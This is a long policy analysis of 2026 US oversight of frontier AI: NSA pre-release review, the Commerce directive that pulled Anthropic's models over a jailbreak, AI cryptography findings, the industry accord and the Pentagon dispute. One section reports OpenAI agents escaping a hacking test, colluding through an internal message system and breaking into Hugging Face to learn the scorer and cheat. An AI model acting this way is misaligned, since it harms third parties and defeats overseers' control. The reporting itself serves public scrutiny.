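The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with five steps:

1. Several agencies, including the NSA, develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as *covered frontier models*.
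3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners."
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

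The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, though Breaking Defense and others describe them as the 30 days before public release. The order does not specify how much time passes between the partners' access and public release, so a developer that followed every step could delay its public release by more than a month. Sacks's claim that the process causes no delay is true only if the company makes its own final preparations at the same time, or would have given some customers early access anyway.

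The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software vulnerabilities would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI can test for biological risks under its own agreements, but the order does not list the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, among those the NSA director should consult before designating a model.

The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot cite the order as their authority for a licensing system, but they keep the powers they have under other laws. Officials and journalists often describe the clause as a ban on compulsory licensing, which overstates its effect. Congress, by contrast, did restrict an agency's powers when it barred the FAA from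 writing passenger safety rules for spaceflight. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers under another law.

### Anthropic's models withdrawn, OpenAI's delayed

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

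The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, so the fullest account is the company's own. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that the method exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot check its description against the government's evidence.

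Anthropic had also cooperated before the launch. In the preceding weeks, its staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Taking part in this review did not protect the company once the model was on sale.

The directive's legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but they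 usually concerned particular customers. The article reports no known precedent for a letter that covered all foreigners everywhere.

On June 30 the department ended the restrictions. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required," as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The models had been unavailable for 18 days.

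In late June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Access began with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving it "customer by customer." Company executives could not explain how officials made those decisions. OpenAI sent a list of customers and received feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

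CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, about two weeks after the limited release. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

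OpenAI has confirmed the government's request. It announced that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request," as quoted in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). Altman also said publicly that this was not how the company preferred to release models, which makes the case unusually clear evidence of steering. However, the known effects were a delay of about two weeks and a restricted list of first customers. Neither side has said that the extra testing led OpenAI to change the model or its safeguards.

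### The framework of August

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary process. On August 4, administration officials went over the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) also lists Google and Meta among those invited. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only companies that might take part would know the details.

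Officials have not published a list of participants. OpenAI was the first lab to commit publicly to the process, on June 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order*. Five companies have testing agreements with CAISI, but those agreements are separate from the NSA's program and do not show that a company has joined it.

The White House told developers in August that the program would leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. This is a strange omission for a safety program, because testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for any others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The exclusion may partly be because much of the competition in open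 models comes from China, whose developers are beyond the program's reach. However, it also exempts American companies that the program could cover.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference on August 27, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might test a model for dangers, use it through the company's ordinary service, or run a copy on government computers for its own work.

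According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the NSA was using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute because of the Commerce Department's action. Using the models probably makes the NSA a better judge of what they can do, but it also means that the official who decides which models are dangerous runs an agency that benefits when models get better at hacking.

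### Whether a company can refuse

A developer can legally ignore the program. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, notes that the order sets no penalty for staying out. But it warns that a company that does so may find it harder to win government contracts, get early help from federal cybersecurity programs or become a trusted partner for other companies' models.

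The Anthropic directive added a more serious risk. After June 12, every American lab knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market with a private letter. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later, and its executives had very likely thought about what had just happened to their main rival. But fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the directive.

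The review is legally optional but hard to refuse for a company about to release a closed model with strong hacking abilities. Under the review, the government asks little or nothing of developers whose models are open-weight or pose dangers other than hacking.

In December, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or his sources.

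Some of VandeHei's claim matches the public record. The government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and held back GPT-5.6, so "several" might refer only to these three models from two companies. But no company has said publicly that officials rejected one of its models outright, and no official has confirmed such a rejection. VandeHei may know of secret cases, and a lab that had quietly dropped a model would have little reason to announce it.

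Two days later the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if other parts of the government were slowing it, since the Commerce Department sent the directive to Anthropic and White House offices made the request to OpenAI.

### The cryptography findings

The NSA's denial was a response to reports about research on encryption. The leading labs had been testing how well their unreleased models could find weaknesses in *cryptography*, the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. VandeHei reports that since the summer at least three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected. The labs had not broken the encryption in common use, but they thought it plausible that they could with enough computing power.

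The public learned of this during the week of Monday, November 30. That day, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on *post-quantum* encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Independent experts said the attack was not practical. On Wednesday, the NSA urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum encryption, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed in private. Those discoveries concerned older encryption methods and were unrelated to Monday's announcement, but readers could easily confuse the two.

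The government also gave two different descriptions of the danger on the same day. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its own notice, but said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, because a weakness that nobody can use today still matters for information that must stay secret for many years. Neither document explained this, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

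On Thursday the New York Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. By the next day, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei gave a similar account on Sunday, but attributed the request to the Trump administration and wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied. The NSA disputed the reports on December 8.

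The evidence for the request therefore comes from two news organizations' unnamed sources, and the agency has rejected their account. The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both published on December 5 does not settle the matter, because it mentions neither a request to pause nor a pause. In it, the companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet." They said they had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

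The two labs also said they had limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or the dates of the discoveries. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. These steps resemble the second part of the reported request, which would have confined the work to a small group. But a careful company might have taken them anyway, so they are weak evidence that the government changed what the labs did.

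### Whether slowing the research would help

The best argument for a pause is that the research could help the attackers it is meant to protect against. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. Replacing the encryption in millions of systems takes years. Until then, each new detail about a weakness helps an attacker more than a defender who already knows the encryption needs replacing.

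Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, argued against slowing down. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she favored careful disclosure but warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She argued that an adversary can find the same weakness independently, and that a pause in American labs would only make defenders learn of it later. She added that trying to break cryptography also strengthens it, as the AES competition had shown. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she also urged organizations to prepare faster for post-quantum encryption, and did not think the findings showed that current encryption was failing.

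Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay in their statement. Her argument suits their interests, since both want to keep doing this research, but it is convincing on searching for weaknesses. Nobody would have known to hurry if the labs had not looked. The labs had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Her argument is less convincing on developing a known weakness into a complete attack, which adds little to the case for replacing the system and creates something worth stealing. Limiting that work and keeping its results under strict security would be easier to defend than a general pause.

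The NSA is an awkward choice to oversee such a limit, because a weakness known only to the agency and a few companies would help it read foreign communications. In this case it told everyone to replace the vulnerable systems, and VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected, which suggests the agency put defense ahead of spying. But outsiders cannot tell how long it waited, because the companies are keeping the dates of their discoveries secret.

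The NSA was in a better position than in the late 1970s, when it had to ask dozens of independent academics to submit their papers voluntarily. This time only a few companies had the most sensitive results, and they brought them to the government themselves. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with enough skilled people to test the most advanced models and handle an encryption emergency. That expertise gives companies a reason to consult the agency even when no law requires it. Its secrecy also helps, because companies can share findings that they would never put in a public filing.

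### No public standard, appeal or penalty

The same secrecy makes the review a poor substitute for a safety requirement. Carmakers could challenge an imprecise crash test in court, but an AI developer cannot easily challenge a classified benchmark. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, complained that even if a developer declines the program, the NSA can still label its model through a test "you can't see or contest."

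Koopman's point needs a qualification, because the NSA can test any public model but would normally need the developer's help to test one that is still inside the lab. The label also carries no legal duties of its own, though it could affect how officials and customers treat a company, and the order gives the company no way to challenge the label. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate," and under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

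The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Publishing them would show attackers which abilities matter most and let a developer train its model to do badly on those questions while keeping the underlying skill. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. The government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and what a company can do if it disagrees, without revealing any questions. Senator Budd's office went further in its *CAISI Letter* (2026) and argued that publishing test findings helps other researchers.

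Anthropic has asked for a formal process even though it would give the government more power. In its June statement, it said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." A Senate bill would make government access to new models mandatory. Just Security warns that the Commerce Department may have no choice but to keep sending private, one-off directives unless Washington considers broader AI safety rules.

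Those directives are a crude tool. In June the government had no option between asking a company to cooperate and cutting off all its foreign users. The cutoff in practice shut down a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The government could not fine Anthropic for a weak safeguard, or set a deadline for a repair and leave the model running until then. Since 1974, NHTSA has been able to order carmakers to repair defects for free, and it has rarely needed to take a whole car model off the road to get the repairs.

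## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the government response

Governments often pass safety laws only after people have seen the harm. Congress passed the car safety act of 1966 after a year of hearings about deaths on the road. Leung expects governments to tighten control of AI in a phase that often begins with an accident. One candidate for that accident came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. By early December, the break-in had helped produce a voluntary agreement, a federal task force and a lawsuit, but no new federal law.

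### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

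Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. Some that got stuck discovered they could leave messages for others in an internal system that supplied their software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the fullest outside account of what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. They ran programs on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

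The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online. The effort was pointless in either case, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused to take part.

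### What failed

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run that software on these tests. OpenAI believes the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It had also left out several protections it gives to models used by customers.

Staff had missed earlier signs. In late May one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the system that supplied their software. Security staff rebuilt it, inadvertently erasing the messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading the response did not know that agents had been communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20, and it told the public the next day. A duty to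 report incidents quickly would have done little good that week, because OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report.

OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot," then took expensive steps that no regulator had ordered. It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

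OpenAI also chose to let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at its offices. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. More troublingly, METR admits it knew a report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings. The National Transportation Safety Board did not need an invitation from Scaled Composites to investigate the crash of SpaceShipTwo, but no federal agency has a comparable job for AI.

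METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder. By late August, Anthropic and Meta had also reported that their models had escaped containment (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Members of Congress expressed alarm, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed federal lawmakers.

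### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

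Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of checks at length:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior "during training and deployment." It watches for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways."
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
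3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The first layer responds to the events of July. The second might have prevented them, since a team with that job should have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring software was not running on its most dangerous tests. The accord's wording may still not cover a similar attack, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which is arguably neither training nor deployment. A careful company would read the wording broadly, but the accord does not require it to.

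The third layer goes further than California's SB 53, which does not require labs to hire outside evaluators. Its weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak set of controls worked as planned. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly complains that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

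The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police one another. House Speaker Mike Johnson, standing beside Trump, described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Zuckerberg said the executives had drafted the principles themselves.

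The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (NPR, 2026) that companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had previously promised to. Outside testing, for example, was among the 2023 commitments. The accord therefore mostly formalizes what companies were already doing or had promised. It may have influenced a company that had no board committee or outside auditor, but nobody has published evidence that any company changed its practice because of it.

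The accord leaves open a move beyond voluntary promises, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. The 2023 commitments also anticipated regulation, but no federal regulation followed. Trump gave little sign that it would this time. Earlier on the day of the signing, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Amodei was more cautious, telling the meeting that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion."

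Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. This is a reasonable argument against writing technical methods into law, but it is less persuasive against penalizing a company for failing to use the method it chose.

### A blocked bill and a new task force

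Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a firmer rule that would have required developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before release. Trump's voluntary June process set 30 days, and the May draft set a maximum twice as long as Warner's period. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked Warner's bill by objecting the same day. One senator can do this when a sponsor tries to pass a bill without a full debate, so the objection is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for it.

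Warner's bill would have made pre-release review mandatory, but this probably would not have prevented the break-in. The model that drove the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a requirement that takes effect 45 days before release would never have applied to it. To cover such a model, a law would have to apply to training and testing inside the company, where lawmakers have been slower to intervene. SB 53 requires only confidential risk summaries for this internal work.

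The White House instead created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4. It is named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser in the White House, is also a member. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

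The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and "model control and accountability." According to the White House, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

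Its leaders nevertheless warned companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility." Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

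The federal system could be useful even without fines, if it works. It is supposed to collect early warnings, whereas California did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in because the harm fell below its threshold. But a company that stays silent would break no federal reporting rule. The task force's power comes from the agencies its leaders run and from what happened in June, when the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline with a private letter. Companies therefore have good reason to answer the task force's questions, but less reason to volunteer a problem that nobody outside has noticed, particularly if the chairman of a consumer protection agency will read the report.

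### Using the laws that already exist

State and federal enforcers could act without waiting for Congress, because general laws on business conduct also apply to AI companies. These laws can be flexible enough to cover events that no legislator foresaw.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state mainly alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The suit relies on two old legal duties. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can argue that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures. Public nuisance law forbids unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares, such as public safety.

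The civil penalties the state is seeking are small, but under the Unfair Competition Law a judge can also order a company to stop a practice. In a nuisance case, the judge can order *abatement*, which means removing the danger or paying someone else to remove it. If California won, a judge could in principle require OpenAI to run its monitoring software on every hacking test and let an outsider verify that it did. That order would be a safety requirement, but it would apply only to OpenAI.

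Local governments in California have used nuisance law against an industry before, when they sued paint makers in 2000 over lead paint in homes. That case took 19 years to end in a $305 million settlement, and AI changes much faster than that. OpenAI can also argue that an attack on one company, in which nobody was physically hurt, did not harm the public at large. The state's claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove than its nuisance claim, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did.

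The FTC has gone less far. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena compels a company to provide evidence but does not accuse it of anything. The law at issue is the general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

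The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of that ban, but it can order the company to change its conduct. These orders often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments, and the FTC can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks one. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

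This power also gives the September accord slightly more legal weight than its text does. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models when none does, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The agency would still be enforcing only honesty about safety, so a company that made few promises would face little risk under the ban on deception. The ban on unfair practices could also cover conduct that causes substantial harm, whatever the company has said, but the FTC would have to show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm.

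### Companies that asked for rules

Carmakers resisted federal safety rules for decades, and spaceflight companies have lobbied to keep the ban on such rules for their industry. In 2026, many people who build frontier AI asked for government restrictions, but the federal government declined to impose them.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter was unusual because the people who signed it worked for the companies that would have to slow down.

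In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed it. Amodei proposed detailed legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A lab that developed a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

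The waiting period addresses a danger that pre-release review misses. If each model speeds up work on the next, a lab could develop several generations before anyone outside had examined the first. Evaluators inside the lab and authority over training would also cover models that a lab never plans to sell, like the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei opposes a general pause, so under this plan development would continue between the stops.

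The labs appealed to Washington again in December. The administration had shown in June that it was willing to restrict particular models through private letters and requests. It was much less willing to support public rules that would apply to every lab and that a company could challenge in court.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes an industry bending regulation to serve itself. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries with enough political power will use the state to keep out new competitors, and many licensing rules have had that effect.

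Sacks's charge is credible here. Outside testing and resident evaluators would cost a smaller lab nearly as much as a large one, so Anthropic could afford them far more easily than a new rival. The government lacks experts and would probably recruit them from the leading labs or rely on those labs' tests, which would then become the standard. A company that shaped the rules would also understand them before anyone else did. A power to block training is especially risky, because officials could use it to protect companies they favored. These problems would remain even if the labs' fear of AI is sincere, and the rules could still leave three companies in control of the technology.

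OpenAI paused some training after July, and in September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Companies that want to slow down are usually said to keep going because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and Anthropic gave roughly that reason when it dropped its own promise to pause. An agreement among competitors to slow down together could also break antitrust law. A public rule would solve both problems, so safety-minded companies have a reason to want one even if they have no interest in excluding rivals.

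The terms of Amodei's plan also fit the capture theory poorly. Its heaviest duties would fall on the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The waiting period would most disadvantage the leading lab, because slower companies could use those months to catch up. Letting the government block training could hurt Anthropic more than most labs, because the government had already taken its models offline once. Employees who signed the July letter often hold shares in their companies, so they too stood to lose money if development slowed.

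Companies can capture a government by preventing rules as well as by writing them. Sacks and Zuckerberg both lobbied Trump in May against an order that would have created a testing regime for advanced models, according to Fortune (2026). Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the weaker June version the industry's "latest victory" in its effort to avoid heavier oversight. Four months later, executives drafted voluntary principles and the president signed them. If capture means an industry gets the regulation it wants, that accord is at least as good an example as Amodei's bill.

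The charge is therefore a good reason to examine particular terms, but a poor reason to have no rules. Congress could exempt small developers, publish the standards, pay evaluators well enough to keep them independent and refuse any shield from lawsuits. If a government rejected every proposal a company supports, companies could easily defeat a proposal they dislike by supporting it.

### What the November elections changed

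Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centers. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. But it found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and those favoring safety rules did well, which may make legislators less afraid of the industry's money.

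The most immediate change is who runs the committees. The majority chooses which hearings to hold, and committees can issue subpoenas, so Congress could demand OpenAI's internal records instead of relying on what the company chose to share with METR. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale says it expects hearings and subpoenas. Ribicoff's hearings on car safety began in a similar way, more than a year before Congress passed a law.

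Passing a law will be harder. A single senator can still block attempts to skip debate, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes, though two-thirds of both houses can override him. Transformer wrote that strong legislation had become much more likely but would need his signature. A bill that made the accord's four layers compulsory would be the easiest for him to accept, because he has already signed a document suggesting it. To accept a power to stop training runs, he would have to abandon his promise never to hold the technology back.

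## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its AI models. Anthropic refused, and the department declared it a risk to national security. The government put more pressure on Anthropic than it usually puts on AI companies, and it wanted fewer limits on use.

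### The contract and the two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and relations were good. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

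Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its other customers. The military's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Only the contract imposed these two limits. Anthropic could not see how the military used its models and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

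In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's place on a new Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on the last two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

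The Pentagon would not accept any restriction beyond the law. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

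Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

He signed the formal decision on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and the department soon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In September, it said it had stopped using them.

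### Two laws, two designations

A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier whose products someone might tamper with, for example by hiding spyware in them. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the government had never applied one to an American company before Anthropic.

Hegseth used two laws, which the law firm Jones Walker describes as a narrow defense statute and a law that applies across federal purchasing. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts and filed both cases on March 9.

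| | Defense statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply chain act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the tampering | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the designation blocked | Anthropic's products in the department's national security systems, whether it sold them directly or through a contractor | The department's contracts with Anthropic, and contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department |
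| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25, rehearing requested |

Hegseth's announcement went further than either law. Both laws concern what the government buys, directly or through contractors, while the announcement also covered contractors' private business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out in March that a company could not have served as a defense contractor if Claude powered its customer service chatbot.

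### What it cost Anthropic

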